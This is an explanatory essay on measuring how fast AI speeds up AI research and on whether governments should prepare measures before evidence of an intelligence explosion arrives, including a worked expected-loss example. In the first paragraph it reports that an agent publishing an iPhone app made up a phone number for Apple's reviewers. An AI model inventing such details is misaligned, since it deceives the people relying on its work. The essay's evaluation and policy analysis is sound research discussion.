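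Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving agents a few long tasks in the real world and reading closely what they do. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed avoidable human help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000. Building the app accounted for only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

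Ordinary benchmarks would have missed both the success and the invented phone number. Benchmarks often overstate what agents can do, but they can also understate it, since an agent may fail because of a login puzzle unrelated to the skill being tested. But one success shows only that an agent can do a task, not how often it would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that a few trials aren't enough to rank models reliably.

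Outside assessments of companies would be more useful if reviewers repeated them. METR's estimate for Anthropic varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If METR repeated the assessment every six months with the same method, a rise from 2 to 4 would suggest a real increase even if both figures were somewhat wrong. Publishing more of the evidence would let others look for mistakes, though METR found much of it ambiguous. An assessment of one company also can't show what its rivals are doing.

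### If the evidence comes too late

All these studies take time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. A company working at twice the old pace would make 22 weeks' worth of progress in that time, and at ten times the old pace it would make more than two years' worth. Rodriguez adds that each faster generation leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next one.

Well-informed outsiders can also be slow to notice an acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. Even a good test can fail to detect a coming intelligence explosion. In the invented example, half of all explosions happen without the warning result.

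Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. Governments would develop ways to pause particular work in data centres, ways to check compliance with international agreements, and emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI. Some safeguards take years to set up. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also rejects waiting until a risk is immediate before preparing for it.

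One argument against acting on weak evidence is that strict limits would certainly delay useful products, while the danger they guard against might not exist. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed emergency powers to slow down every company except one it favours. Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritise reducing uncertainty and building resilience, since both help in almost any future.

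The argument that the evidence may come too late also has a logical problem, because it would justify drastic action against any imagined disaster that gives no warning. Reassuring results have to count as well. Anyone who would raise their estimate from 20% to 71% if the result appeared has to lower it to 12% if it doesn't.

The two arguments conflict less once we count the losses each measure would itself cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explosion would cause a loss of 100 units, and that stopping AI development in time would halve that loss but cause a separate loss of 20 units. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance of an explosion is above 40%, so it is worthwhile at 71% but not at 20%. If nobody had prepared, and stopping at that late stage prevented only a tenth of the loss from an explosion, it would not be worthwhile even at 71%. Preparing now to stop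 quickly is therefore worthwhile, though in this example only if the preparation causes a loss of no more than about 2 units. Inspections that caused a loss of 1 unit and prevented a tenth of the loss from an explosion would be worthwhile at any chance above 10%.

The answer depends as much on the size of the loss as on its probability. Someone who put the loss at 1,000 units, because it included everyone's death, would want to stop immediately at a probability of 20%. So the disagreement over whether to wait for more evidence is partly about values, and experiments can't settle that part.

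*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading. A threshold based on expected progress gives people more time to act than one that waits for proof, but everyone else has to rely on the company's forecast of its own models.
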